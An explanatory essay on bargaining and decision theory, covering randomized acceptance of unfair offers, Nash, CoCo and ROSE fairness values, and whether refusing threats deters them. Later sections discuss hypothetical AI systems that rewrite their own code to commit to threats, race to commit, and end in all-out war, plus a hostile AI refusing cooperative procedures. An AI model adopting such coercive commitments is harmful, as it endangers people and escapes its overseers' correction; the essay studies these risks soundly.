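In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the other considered its fair share. In the example, the first agent would get 11 and the second 12, so both would do better than with 10 and 11. However, an agent could then claim a larger fair share for itself without affecting its own payoff. Another commenter worried about "pirates", agents who choose whatever hurts the other side most when they are otherwise indifferent. Even a tiny penalty for unfair claims would stop pirates from making them. The margin below 5/6 provides such a penalty in the Ultimatum Game.

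Yudkowsky's 2013 principle requires a bargain that is worse for both sides, which the Ultimatum Game lacks because any split the responder accepts divides the whole $10. Randomizing creates such a bargain. If the responder accepts an offer of $4 five times in six, the proposer gets $5 on average and the responder gets $3.33. According to Samin, one commenter in 2013 nearly found this solution but left out the small margin.

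The Arbital page, which Yudkowsky last edited in August 2016, already contains the probabilistic version. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, generalized the 2013 idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. *Planecrash* later made the rule a lesson for children dividing 12 sweets. A child offered 5 accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, and a child offered 4 accepts with a probability further below 6/8. The children understand that a refusal is not a punishment, because everybody follows the same procedure. A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* calls random refusal the "typical algorithm" for enforcing fairness.

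In 2024, Samin extended the rule to threats and commitments outside the division of a gain, in a post that he also issued as a paper. Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that his definition of an unexploitable agent ruled out giving in to blackmail. Under that definition, an agent could do worse than it would without a bargain only if its opponent also did worse. Yielding every time would violate this condition, but yielding at random may not. If a firm pays just under two thirds of the time, both it and the sender do worse, on average, than if he had never sent the threat.

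### When the target does not know the payoffs

A target rarely knows how much the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat. Samin advises refusing if you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs. If you know something, he advises yielding with a probability low enough that you are certain it gives nobody a reason to threaten you. In practice, this means assuming the largest gain and the smallest loss the threatener might plausibly have. If the firm thinks that suing would cost the sender between $5,000 and $20,000, it should pay less than a third of the time. If the true cost is $20,000, this caution raises the firm's average loss from about $16,700 to about $23,300.

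Small errors in how often the target yields matter most when the stakes are high. A responder who accepts $4 one percentage point too often gives the proposer an extra 6 cents. In Chicken, raising the chance of swerving from 97% to 98% raises the other driver's expected payoff from 1.85 to 2.90, well above the fair payoff of 2. If his payoff from a crash were −50 instead of −100, the highest chance of swerving that keeps his threat unprofitable would drop to 94.5%, and swerving 97% of the time would reward the threat. Few people could estimate how bad a head-on collision would be for a stranger with this much precision.

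The target must also consider what the other side can do after a refusal. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that selling a buyer half as many paperclips, at an unfairly low price per clip, doesn't deter him if he can buy the other half next door on the same terms. Similarly, if a proposer can respond to a refusal by taking his money to another responder, and expects to get $3 from her instead of nothing, then C is −3 and the limit for a $4 offer falls from 5/6 to 2/3.

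### When the proposer can try again

In real bargaining, a proposer whose offer fails can usually make another. One of Samin's readers pointed out that a responder who applied the rule to each offer separately would then do very badly. With 12 sweets to divide, the proposer could offer 1, then 2 if that failed, and so on up to an even split, and would keep about 10.3 sweets on average.

The reader suggested that the responder could refuse to consider any further unfair offers after turning down the first. Samin replied that a proposer could still exploit this by demanding a 9:1 split of $10 and then offering 5:5 if the demand failed. He estimated that the first demand would succeed half the time, which would give the proposer an average of $7 and the responder $3. With the rule's actual limit of 5/9, the result is slightly worse for her:

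- The proposer expects 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5, or about $7.22.
- The responder expects 5/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 5, or about $2.78.

If the proposer can fall back on an even split, a refusal is worth $5 to him, so C in the formula is −5 and the highest safe chance of accepting is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), which is zero. Samin also concluded, without the formula, that he would always reject the first offer from someone who will improve it, explain the rule, and make it clear that a further refusal would end the negotiation. Alternatively, the responder could make counteroffers in her own favour until the other side stopped making concessions, and randomize only whether to accept its final offer.

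Both suggestions require the responder to know which offer is final. The reader also worried that a buyer might have an honest reason to come back. He may walk away, discover that his alternative is worse than he thought, and return with a better offer. If the responder has sworn not to reopen talks, they both lose a good deal, but if she is willing to reopen them, a buyer who was only testing her can tell the same story. The reader could not find a strategy that accommodated the first buyer without letting the second exploit it, and Samin did not supply one. Evidence that the responder can check, such as a rival seller's written quote, would help in some cases.

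### Proving that chance decided

The threatener must believe that the target will sometimes refuse. If he expects her to ignore the dice and accept $4, he will offer $4.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes one attempt to deal with this. The writer gave his boss the odds in advance, in what he called a flight curve. His boss did not watch him roll the die, and he said that if he had rolled low, he would not have wanted to reveal that he was looking for another job. He offered to use a random number generator and give his employer a hash of the seed in advance. A hash is a code that reveals nothing useful about a well-chosen secret number but lets others check later that nobody has changed it. His employer didn't think this was necessary. It would not have been enough anyway, because someone who chooses his own seed can try several and keep the one he likes. The usual remedy is for both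 sides to commit to secret numbers and then combine them.

The curve also differed from Yudkowsky's rule, which always accepts a fair offer. The employee gave himself a 10% chance of leaving after an average rating, even if he deserved it. If he deserved the top rating, that 10% chance would make an average rating unprofitable only if losing him would cost the company more than nine times what it saved by underrating him.

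One reader liked the idea but imagined having to explain a breakup by saying that a partner's snoring had called for rolling a 20-sided die, which came up 2. Another asked Samin how anyone could announce such a procedure without being accused of gambling with lives. Samin suggested publishing statistics on past decisions, or openly never giving in to some kinds of threat. Statistics would work reasonably well for small, frequent demands. A responder who refuses one $4 offer in six has less than a 5% chance of accepting 17 in a row, so such a run would be good evidence that she isn't following the rule. In Chicken, the same test would require a run of more than 100 threats, and a driver following the rule would probably crash before the end of it.

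Another commenter thought the target could be unpredictable without using dice. His example was China, which he thought had too few missiles to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack but built decoy silos so that an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all. This can deter an attacker, but the attacker has to guess the odds. If he guesses too high a chance that the target will yield, he will make the threat.

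### The cost of honest disagreement

Even when both sides are honest, the rule wastes some of the possible gains. Suppose a proposer sincerely believes he deserves $6 because he did more of the work, while the responder believes in an even split. He offers $4, and she refuses one time in six, so they lose an average of one sixth of the $10, or about $1.67. If he believed he deserved $7, they would lose an average of two sevenths. The loss shrinks as their views converge. If they differ by one cent, the rule wastes an average of about 2 cents, whereas outright refusal would waste the whole $10.

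In some settings, they could waste less. If the responder could accept $4 on condition that the proposer gave slightly more than $1 to charity, the proposer would end up with just under $5 and the responder would keep her $4. This would be close to Armstrong's proposal with a small penalty added. The rules of the Ultimatum Game don't allow such a condition, but a contract could include one.

Agents probably cannot avoid waste altogether. According to Arbital, Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always reach an efficient outcome without giving agents an incentive to lie about their utility functions, the numbers that represent what they want. Yudkowsky designed his rule to remove the analogous incentive to lie about what is fair while giving up as little efficiency as possible.

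A critic of Samin's post thought that the losses could be much larger outside simple games. When agents bargain over many issues at once, their ideas of fairness may differ so much that the rule does almost as badly as never giving in. For example, if a contract had five clauses and the responder had a one-in-six chance of refusing each, with any refusal ending the deal, the contract would survive only 40% of the time. The responder could avoid compounding these chances by judging the contract as a whole, but the disagreement about fairness would remain. The children in *Planecrash* reduce their losses by gradually agreeing on what is fair, but an agent that revises its idea of fairness whenever others refuse its offers gives them a reason to refuse more often.

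## Which split counts as fair, and whether threats can move it

The acceptance rule works with any standard of fairness, so it matters whether a threatener can change which split the standard counts as fair. If he could enlarge his fair share by finding a new way to hurt the target, he could ask for that larger share and the target would agree. The rule therefore removes the incentive to threaten only if the power to do harm doesn't affect the fair split. Several of the best-known definitions of a fair split don't meet this condition.

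### Nash's two versions

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two agents who know what each will get if they fail to agree. As *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) states it, the rule selects the agreement that maximizes

(u − u\*)(v − v\*),

where u and v are the two agents' payoffs and u\* and v\* are their payoffs in the fall-back outcome. Suppose a street vendor would sell a burrito for anything above $2 and a tourist would pay up to $14. The product (p − 2)(14 − p) is highest at a price of $8, so each gains $6. Whenever the agents can pay each other in money, the Nash solution splits the gain over the fall-back outcome equally.

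Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions:

- No other agreement is better for both agents.
- The units in which the agents express their payoffs make no difference.
- Agents in identical positions get the same.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen changes nothing.

The last condition is the most controversial. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, but a law caps the second agent's share at $5. The Nash solution is still $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so the split is about $6.67 and $3.33. Two honest agents who know all the payoffs can therefore disagree about what is fair.

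In the 1950 version, the agents cannot change the fall-back outcome, but in 1953 Nash let them choose it. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) restates the later game: each agent chooses a threat and then, knowing both threats, demands a payoff. If the demands are incompatible, the agents carry out their threats, so a threat can change the agreement without anyone carrying it out. If payoffs are in money, an agent gains half a dollar for every dollar by which its threat would hurt the other side more than itself.

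### From contributions to competition

The Shapley value divides a total among any number of players according to what each contributes. If the players join a group one at a time, each raises the group's earnings by an amount that can depend on the order in which they join. The Shapley value gives each player the average of that amount over all possible orders. For example, if Alice can earn $10 alone, Bob can earn $20 alone and together they can earn $50, Alice adds $10 when she joins first and $30 when she joins second. She gets the average, $20, and Bob gets $30.

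Working out what a group can earn is straightforward when outsiders can't affect its earnings. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether the outsiders would ignore the group, compete with it or attack it. The version of the value that Nash, Shapley and Harsanyi developed for such games deliberately includes attacks. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes it as an estimate of what each player's position is worth, including the player's ability to threaten the others.

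For two players who can pay each other, there is a simple formula. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, divide a game into a part in which the players' interests coincide and a part in which they are opposed. If a and b are Alice's and Bob's payoffs, each gets (a + b)/2 in the first part. In the second, Alice gets (a − b)/2 and Bob gets the negative of this. The second part is a zero-sum game, and its value is what Alice can guarantee herself when Bob plays as well as possible against her. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is then:

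- for Alice, half the best joint total plus the value of the zero-sum game;
- for Bob, half the best joint total minus that value.

Kalai and Kalai's main example has two hot-dog vendors choosing between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they can sell 100. If they choose the same place, they share the customers. The first vendor makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. Together they earn the most, $240, when the second takes the beach and the first takes the airport. In the zero-sum game both go to the beach, where the second vendor earns $50 more than the first. The CoCo value splits the $240 equally, then moves half of that $50 difference from the first vendor to the second, which leaves the first with $95 and the second with $145. To reach this split, the second vendor pays the first $55 to stay at the airport.

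### A button that nobody presses

The same formula gives a less attractive result when one player can hurt the other. Suppose Alice and Bob can pay each other, and each gets 5 if both cooperate and nothing otherwise. Their best joint total is 10. Their payoffs are always equal, so the zero-sum game is worth 0 and the CoCo value is 5 each.

If Alice now has a button that lowers her payoff by 1 and Bob's by 5, pressing it changes (a − b)/2 from 0 to (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. Bob can't prevent this, so the zero-sum game is now worth 2 to her. The best joint total is still 10, because pressing the button could only reduce it. Alice's CoCo value is 5 + 2 = 7 and Bob's is 5 − 2 = 3. They cooperate, Bob pays Alice 2, and she never presses the button. Nash's 1953 version gives the same split. The fall-back outcome is −1 for Alice and −5 for Bob, agreement raises their total by 16, and adding half of that gain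 to each payoff gives 7 and 3.

If Bob accepts this as the fair split, then under the acceptance rule he grants a demand for 7 every time. If he still considered 5 each fair, and expected Alice to press the button after a refusal, he would grant it less than 75% of the time.

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that under the CoCo value, a free button that does $1,000 of harm is worth $500 to its owner. Agents who adopt this standard therefore have a reason to keep inventing worse ways to harm each other. If Bob gets an identical button, the two buttons cancel out and the split returns to 5 each, but both agents have had to acquire one.

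In Chicken, the CoCo value is 2 for each driver, the same as the coin toss, as long as a crash is equally bad for both. If a slightly stronger car means one driver would lose 94 in a crash instead of 100, her CoCo value rises to 5 and the other driver's falls to −1, which entitles her to hold course every time.

These calculations assume transferable payoffs: both players value money at a constant rate and can pay each other as much as the solution requires. If Bob could not pay Alice, they could not get 7 and 3. Harsanyi's 1963 solution weights each player's payoffs to extend the idea to games without payments, but it also depends on threats. The problem arises under several formulas. Kalai and Kalai show that, for two players with full information and transferable payoffs, the solutions that Nash, Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal proposed for games where players choose their threats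 all give the CoCo value.

### Which assumption to give up

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule with the following six properties. It achieves the best joint total. A fixed bonus to one player raises that player's value by the same amount. A player who comes out ahead in every outcome gets at least as much as the other. Adding an action that duplicates a mixture of existing ones does not change either player's value. Having more actions never lowers a player's value, and neither does having more information.

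In the button example, these properties lead to 7 for Alice and 3 for Bob. Suppose first that Alice can only press the button, and that Bob has an extra action that gives her 7 and himself 3. Whatever Bob does, Alice comes out 4 ahead, so a rule with these properties must put her at least 4 ahead. The best total is 10, so she gets at least 7. Giving Alice her other actions back can't hurt her, so she still gets at least 7. Taking away Bob's extra action can't help him, and the best total is still 10, so Alice's share doesn't fall. A similar argument shows that Bob gets at least 3.

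Diffractor rejects the step that restores Alice's other actions. Bob might have good reason to make concessions to someone who can't avoid hurting him, but that doesn't mean he should make them to someone who could choose not to. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can expect others to swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the other drivers will want him to swerve some of the time, so gaining an action weakens his bargaining position.

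One reader defended sensitivity to threats, arguing that people recoil from the CoCo value because of empathy, which already belongs in the payoffs, and morality, which reflects agreements they have already reached. Kohlberg and Neyman aim to measure how strong a player's position is, and leaving out the player's weapons would make that measure less accurate. But a target using the acceptance rule needs a standard she can announce and apply without giving others a reason to arm themselves, so for her the sensitivity is a defect.

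A natural alternative is to keep the equal division of the gain but allow only fall-back outcomes that the players would choose if talks failed. Alice would not give up 1 to hurt Bob once there was nothing left to win, so pressing the button is excluded as a fall-back and the split is 5 each. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes using a correlated equilibrium as the fall-back. This is a joint plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, that neither player would gain by departing from. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests a similar restriction, in which each player's fall-back is the best it could secure if the others chose the efficient response that was worst for it. Pressing the button isn't efficient, because both players are better off without it.

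The first proposal has two weaknesses. Many games have several equilibria, with no obvious way to choose between them, and a small change in payoffs can change the result abruptly. If Alice gained just 0.01 from pressing the button, she would press it whenever talks failed, and the split would jump from 5 each to about 7.5 for her and 2.5 for Bob. A commenter also objected that ignoring threats because nobody would carry them out is the kind of reasoning that an updateless agent avoids. If such an agent expects Bob to respond to a policy of pressing the button, it will adopt that policy.

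### The ROSE value

Diffractor's fullest answer is the ROSE value, which stands for random-order surplus extraction. In the two-player version, a coin toss decides who has the initiative. Suppose it is Alice. She commits to a strategy, expecting Bob to respond with whatever is best for him, and pays him just enough to choose the response with the highest joint total instead. The most she can extract in this way is

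S(A) = the maximum, over Alice's strategies, of (best joint total − best payoff Bob could get for himself),

where both terms take her strategy as given. Bob then proposes the plan with the highest joint total of all, M, pays Alice S(A) for her part in it and keeps the rest. If Bob has the initiative, he gets S(B) and Alice gets M − S(B). The ROSE value averages the two cases, so Alice gets (M + S(A) − S(B))/2 and Bob gets (M + S(B) − S(A))/2.

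In the button example, M is 10. If Alice cooperates and doesn't press the button, Bob could get 5, so she extracts 10 − 5 = 5. If she cooperates and presses it, the joint total falls to 4 and Bob's best payoff falls to 0, so she extracts only 4. S(A) is therefore 5. S(B) is also 5, because Alice would not give up 1 to press the button in response to Bob. The ROSE value is 5 each, with or without the button. If Alice enjoyed pressing it enough to gain 0.01, she would get 5.01.

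Under Diffractor's theorem, adding a certain class of weapons to a game leaves every player's ROSE value unchanged. Alongside any ordinary action, each player can destroy any amount of any player's payoff, up to a fixed cap, and harming others doesn't lower the attacker's own payoff. The caps can differ, so one player may have a devastating weapon and another may have none. In the two-player case, the values stay the same because the harm reduces the joint total and the victim's best payoff by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

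Under the ROSE value, the guarantee that a player never loses by having more actions now holds only for the player with the initiative. The table compares the ROSE and CoCo values, with Alice's payoff listed first.

| Game | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, no button | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Cooperation, Alice has the button | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken, a crash costs Alice 94 and Bob 100 | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |
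| Chicken, Alice has no steering wheel | 2, 2 | 5, −1 |

Under the ROSE value, Alice gains nothing from a stronger car but loses 3 when someone installs a steering wheel. So she would want to remove the wheel if Bob would then treat the car as though it had never had one.

Diffractor also connects the ROSE value to Yudkowsky's acceptance rule. Suppose each driver in Chicken thinks the fair outcome is for the other to swerve and get −1. Each follows the rule and prevents the other from getting more than that, so both expect −1 if they can't agree. Moving from there to the best joint total, 4, gains them 6, and if they share that gain equally, each ends up with 2. In this account, both expect −1 without an agreement because each refuses to reward an unfair demand, not because either tries to do as much damage as possible.

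The first attempt to extend the idea to more than two players combined two-player ROSE values with the Shapley formula. It failed in a game about a shared house with a bomb that explodes unless someone gives it a dollar. The bomb, treated as a player, got 0 from exploding and −1 from staying quiet, but the formula gave it a value only slightly above −1, so it did better by exploding. The final version puts all the players in a random order of initiative and averages what each can extract. It always gives a player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone.

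### Conditional threats and unpaid bakers

The theorem does not cover a weapon whose effect depends on what the victim does. Suppose Bob has a cake worth 10 to him and 9 to Alice, and he can keep it or give it to her. The ROSE value is 0 for Alice and 10 for Bob. Giving Alice a button that makes Bob lose 20 whatever he does would not change these values. A trap that makes him lose 20 only if he keeps the cake would. If Alice has the initiative, she could set the trap, and Bob would then give her the cake, which is worth 9 to her. Bob therefore does best to pay her 9 not to set it, and he keeps the cake. Without the initiative, she still gets nothing. On average, Alice gets 4.5 and Bob gets 5.5.

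Diffractor accepts that such threats still benefit the threatener, but the gain depends on what the threatener could get from the victim's compliance, not on how much harm the threat would do. Under the ROSE value, a trap that would harm Bob by 1,000 would still gain Alice only 4.5, whereas the CoCo value gives her 9.5 for the trap that harms him by 20. The ROSE value therefore removes the incentive to make weapons more harmful, but not the incentive to make them more selective.

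One reader questioned whether a fair rule should resist all conditional harm. A homeowner who can defend his gold makes robbery worse for the robber without affecting any other choice. His defence works the same way as Alice's trap, but few people would want a rule that ignored it. Distinguishing the two would require a baseline specifying who starts out with the gold or the cake, which the formula doesn't have.

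Another reader objected that the ROSE value would put a baker out of business. Once Bob has baked a loaf, he can give it to Alice or throw it away, and he gains nothing from throwing it away, so Alice need pay him only a cent. Under the CoCo value she would pay half of what the loaf was worth to her, because Bob could hurt her by throwing it away at no loss to himself. The reader suggested that Bob phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice is certain to want bread, she will commit to paying $1.01. If she has only a 50% chance of wanting it, she could commit to paying $2.02 on the days she does. This covers Bob's costs but leaves him almost no profit, and the reader admitted that the arrangement gets more complicated if Alice doesn't know how much she will want the bread.

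The baker's problem depends on which actions the game includes. If both sides can name a price and walk away, the ROSE value gives the usual midpoint, so a widget worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer sells for $9. But naming a price is also a conditional action, because the seller withholds the widget unless the buyer pays. A rule that resisted every conditional action would stop Alice from profiting from her trap, but it would also stop Bob from charging for his bread.

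There may also be several ROSE solutions when the players can't pay each other. Each is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who chooses the outcome, with the loser free to walk away. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) uses a similar coin toss as the fall-back outcome, but the winner must not leave the loser worse off than necessary. Diffractor suggests that players who prefer different ROSE solutions should bargain again over which one to use, with their worst remaining solution as the new fall-back, until little is left to argue over. A reader replied that an obstinate player could still threaten to ruin everything in the last round. Diffractor answered that the others can at least act so that this player gains nothing by the threat, as in the acceptance rule. Diffractor had not proved that the rounds would converge.

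In a later comment, Diffractor reported finding a solution that might resist conditional threats, then added that it didn't. Diffractor said a second candidate "provably evades" such threats but still needed a lot of work. By September 2025, Diffractor's LessWrong profile listed a separate series on updateless decision theory, but none presenting the second candidate.

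## Whether a policy of not rewarding threats stops them

A driver in Chicken who follows the acceptance rule leaves an opponent who holds course with slightly less than the 2 he could have had from the coin toss. Samin concludes that opponents will choose the toss, and that among AI systems and aliens "~no commitment races happen". The argument has three premises:

1. The threatener can predict the target's policy.
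2. He chooses whatever is best for him given that policy.
3. The target's policy does not change in response to commitments that the threatener makes.

If all three hold, the threatener can see that he would get less from holding course than from the toss, and that no commitment he makes will change this, so he makes no threat.

Little of this depends on logical decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist's critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, gives blackmail as a standard example of when it would be better to be irrational. On the standard view, people known to refuse would receive fewer demands, even though paying may be rational once a demand has arrived. An agent that follows causal decision theory and foresaw this would commit itself to refusing. Both camps can therefore accept that the conclusion follows from the premises, and they disagree about whether the premises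 are true.

### Predicting one target or many

The first premise is most plausible for software. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a hypothetical organization that runs on published source code, so anyone who inspects the code can see that the organization will never give in. The premise is harder to establish for an agent that relies on its way of reasoning rather than an external device. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) points out that such an agent must actually follow an updateless procedure at the critical moment and convince others that it will, which he calls big assumptions.

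A threatener may also know how targets generally behave without being able to predict what a particular one will do. Suppose some drivers follow the rule and swerve 97% of the time when an opponent holds course, while the rest always swerve. Holding course earns the threatener an average of 1.85 against the first kind and 5 against the second, compared with 2 from the coin toss. If more than one driver in 21 always swerves, he does better by holding course against everybody.

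Outright refusal deters this threatener far more effectively. If drivers of the first kind never swerved, he would lose by holding course once they made up more than one driver in 35. The acceptance rule prevents most of the crashes, which spares the threatener as well as the target. Threatening a driver who follows the rule leaves him only slightly worse off than the fair outcome, so he can gain by threatening everyone even if only a few people always yield.

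### The threatener can refuse to adapt too

The second premise has attracted the most criticism. DiGiovanni considers a "Fair Policy" of committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This would settle bargaining if the other side chose its policy as a best response. But an agent that follows the Fair Policy does not best-respond to others, to avoid being exploited, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that the other side will be more accommodating. A threatener may expect many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and so make one regardless of what the target has decided.

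A reply under Samin's post makes the same objection in terms of whether each side's strategy depends on the other's. A target can refuse every threat, or follow the acceptance rule whatever led to the threat, regardless of the threatener's strategy. A threatener can likewise threaten anyone who would have a reason to give in, regardless of their policy on refusal. Such a strategy benefits a target if threateners adapt by leaving her alone, and a threatener if targets adapt by giving in. Both sides seem to face the same decision, and the structure of the game doesn't determine which of them will adapt.

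Chicken shows what can happen if neither does. If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability s, he expects 5s − 100(1 − s) from holding course and −(1 − s) from swerving. Holding course is better when s is more than 99/104, or about 95.2%. If both drivers are 96% confident that the other will swerve, each expects 0.8 from holding course and −0.04 from swerving, so both hold course and get −100. If they also have the option of a coin toss, they need to be about 97.1% confident to hold course, but they can still crash if both are more confident than that.

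Neither driver has miscalculated, and both may be right about how often other drivers hold course. If 4% of drivers do, someone who holds course will meet another who does in only one game in 25, on average. People often argue that very intelligent agents would not fight because both sides could always find an outcome they preferred to fighting. DiGiovanni replies that such an outcome exists in hindsight, but agents have to choose beforehand, when a small risk of a terrible outcome may look worth taking.

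Two copies of the same program that knew they were copies would avoid the crash. Each would know that the other was going to make the same choice, so holding course would mean −100 and they would agree to toss the coin. The no-threat argument would also work if nearly all capable agents were linked in this way, but DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they will be:

- Agents may face high-stakes bargaining before they have become capable enough to converge on the best methods.
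- Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence or take different computational shortcuts.
- The best way to bargain depends on whom one meets, so agents with different histories may learn different ways.

He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and he does not think aggressive demands will be the norm. But he objects to treating this as something game theory has already established.

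In Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure, each side works down a list of bargains that are worse for both until they meet. The procedure has a related weakness, because both sides have to agree to use it. DiGiovanni imagines a well-meaning AI called Friendly and a hostile one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down and doesn't mind conflict very much. It expects the procedure to encourage Friendly to demand more by protecting it from the worst conflict, so it declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which is harder than checking an ordinary commitment.

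### Commitment races

The third premise requires a target who will not adapt even after she learns that the threatener has already committed himself. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents who would not meet this requirement. He calls them consequentialists because they choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about, even if somebody arranged those options maliciously. They give in to credible threats, and they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. For example, a consequentialist will not hand over his lunch money if he thinks it will invite much more bullying. But in some cases the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too small, for this concern to change what he does.

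When two such agents meet, each wants to have committed first. By "first", Kokotajlo means earlier in the agents' reasoning, not earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, and it gives in to any commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. It therefore has an incentive to commit before it has thought much about the other agent, when it is also most likely to commit to something foolish.

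In his main example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while, then modify themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. The earlier example, in which two agents divide $10 and the second can receive at most $5, shows how easily this could happen. The first agent could claim $6.67 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second could claim $5 under Nash, which adds up to more than $10. If the second used the acceptance rule instead of punishing the first, it would accept $3.33 a little under three quarters of the time. This is much better than war, but it still wastes about a quarter of the money on average.

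Yudkowsky answers that only agents who behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent get into such races. Against someone who uses the acceptance rule, a responder who insists on $6 gains nothing by committing earlier. This is a good answer to someone who is deciding whether to commit and knows how Yudkowsky will respond. But someone who has already fixed his demand without considering Yudkowsky's policy will still insist on $6, and both will get nothing one time in six.

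One objection to Kokotajlo is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and could more easily prove that it had done so. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she had no way to commit herself to doing it. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputations.

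*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) accepts that two sides that commit before looking at each other's commitments can end up carrying out threats that ruin both. But it argues that they don't have to hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes provided it hasn't yet read the other side's commitments, by simulating that side or in any other way. Whether this works depends on how cleanly an agent can separate thinking about bargaining from learning about its opponent. An agent that works out what any sensible opponent would demand has already learned something about its actual opponent, and may adjust to what it has learned.

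### What updatelessness leaves unsolved

An updateless agent seems to have no reason to race to commit. It can wait until a threat arrives, work out what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, and do that. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent commitments that are merely ill-considered. If two agents would have clashed only because one had never thought of some impartial way to divide the gain, that agent could adopt the method once it learned of it.

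He worries about the race between agents that have overlooked nothing. Each still prefers not to let its demand depend on the other's, because doing so would weaken its bargaining position. If both follow this policy, they are again playing Chicken and choosing simultaneously. Each will hold course if it judges from its prior, the beliefs it had before learning about this opponent, that the other is likely enough to swerve. Two agents can have different priors, and neither will revise its own if it thinks that doing so would reduce its bargaining power.

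Yudkowsky rejects some critics' description of updateless agents as afraid to learn things. He thinks such an agent can learn anything safely, because it will use the information only as its past self would have wanted. But the agent still has to decide which information its actions will depend on. In a game of Chicken, an agent that responds to what its opponent does can always avoid a crash, but opponents can make it yield. It can prevent this by ignoring what they do, though it will then sometimes crash. Which policy is better depends on the kinds of opponents the agent expects to meet, and an updateless agent has to judge that from its prior.

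It is also hard to say what a past self "would have wanted". If the imagined past self knows everything the agent now knows, it knows that this threatener is already bound, and it may prefer to give in. If it knows much less, it may choose a policy that the agent can now see is a mistake. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad that he could not bind himself to that.

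Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. A program that gets better at Go will eventually beat every human player, but it will never reliably beat a copy of itself. Similarly, as one side in a negotiation gets better at finding agreements, the other may get better at securing a larger share. For this reason DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining from collective action problems such as the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents agree on which outcome they want and being more capable helps them reach it.

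### Stones and envoys

A threatener can also make himself, or whatever he sends, unable to adapt. Samin calls a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs a stone, and says a target should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. One reader objected that because everyone swerves for natural boulders, agents have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature, or to avoid reasoning about other agents at all.

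In reply, Samin distinguished natural boulders from ones that somebody set rolling to make drivers swerve. In his view, someone who becomes a boulder because he expects some agents to swerve is making a threat, even if he did not have this particular target in mind. Samin added that an agent can change how it decides if it finds that its current way encourages others to become boulders.

This works when a driver knows where a boulder came from. If she can't tell, the acceptance formula helps little. Someone who pushes boulders into the road loses almost nothing when a car hits one, so the highest chance of swerving that still deters him is close to zero, and she would have to drive into natural boulders too. That would be absurd if people had pushed only one boulder in a thousand, so she should swerve and accept that she will occasionally reward a threat. But then people can gain by making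 the boulders they push look natural.

A commenter pointed out that a threatener can send an envoy who acts as a boulder instead of becoming one himself. Companies do this when they employ customer service staff whose main task is to send complainants away with nothing and never pass a call upwards. Another commenter thought that envoys raised no new problem, because the target is dealing with whoever benefits, whether that person sends an envoy or becomes a boulder for a single meeting and enjoys the proceeds afterwards. Samin agreed. He also thought that a capable agent does not need envoys, since it can make the same decisions as a negotiator with restricted terms.

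A target that traces an envoy to its sender learns whose incentives matter, but not whether the sender will respond to them. For example, a company will not change its instructions because customers gave up or left if it never hears about those customers.

### The $9 rock

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that no way of making decisions is best in every situation. Its example is a version of the Ultimatum Game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. The post assumes that an agent following logical decision theory would ask for $1 when it faced a rock with "$9" painted on it, since asking for more would get it nothing, so the rock would get $9. A second agent of the same kind in the rock's place could expect no more than $5, because the two agents would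 be in identical positions and could get at most $10 between them.

An agent can't profit from this by turning itself into a $9 rock. Its opponent would know that it had done so on purpose and would ask for more than $1, so only a natural rock gets the $9. The post then generalizes the argument to any agent, X:

- If X always asks for $1 against the $9 rock, then the rock does better against X than a second X would.
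- If X sometimes asks for more, it averages less than $1 against the rock, so a rock with "$1" painted on it would do better in its place.

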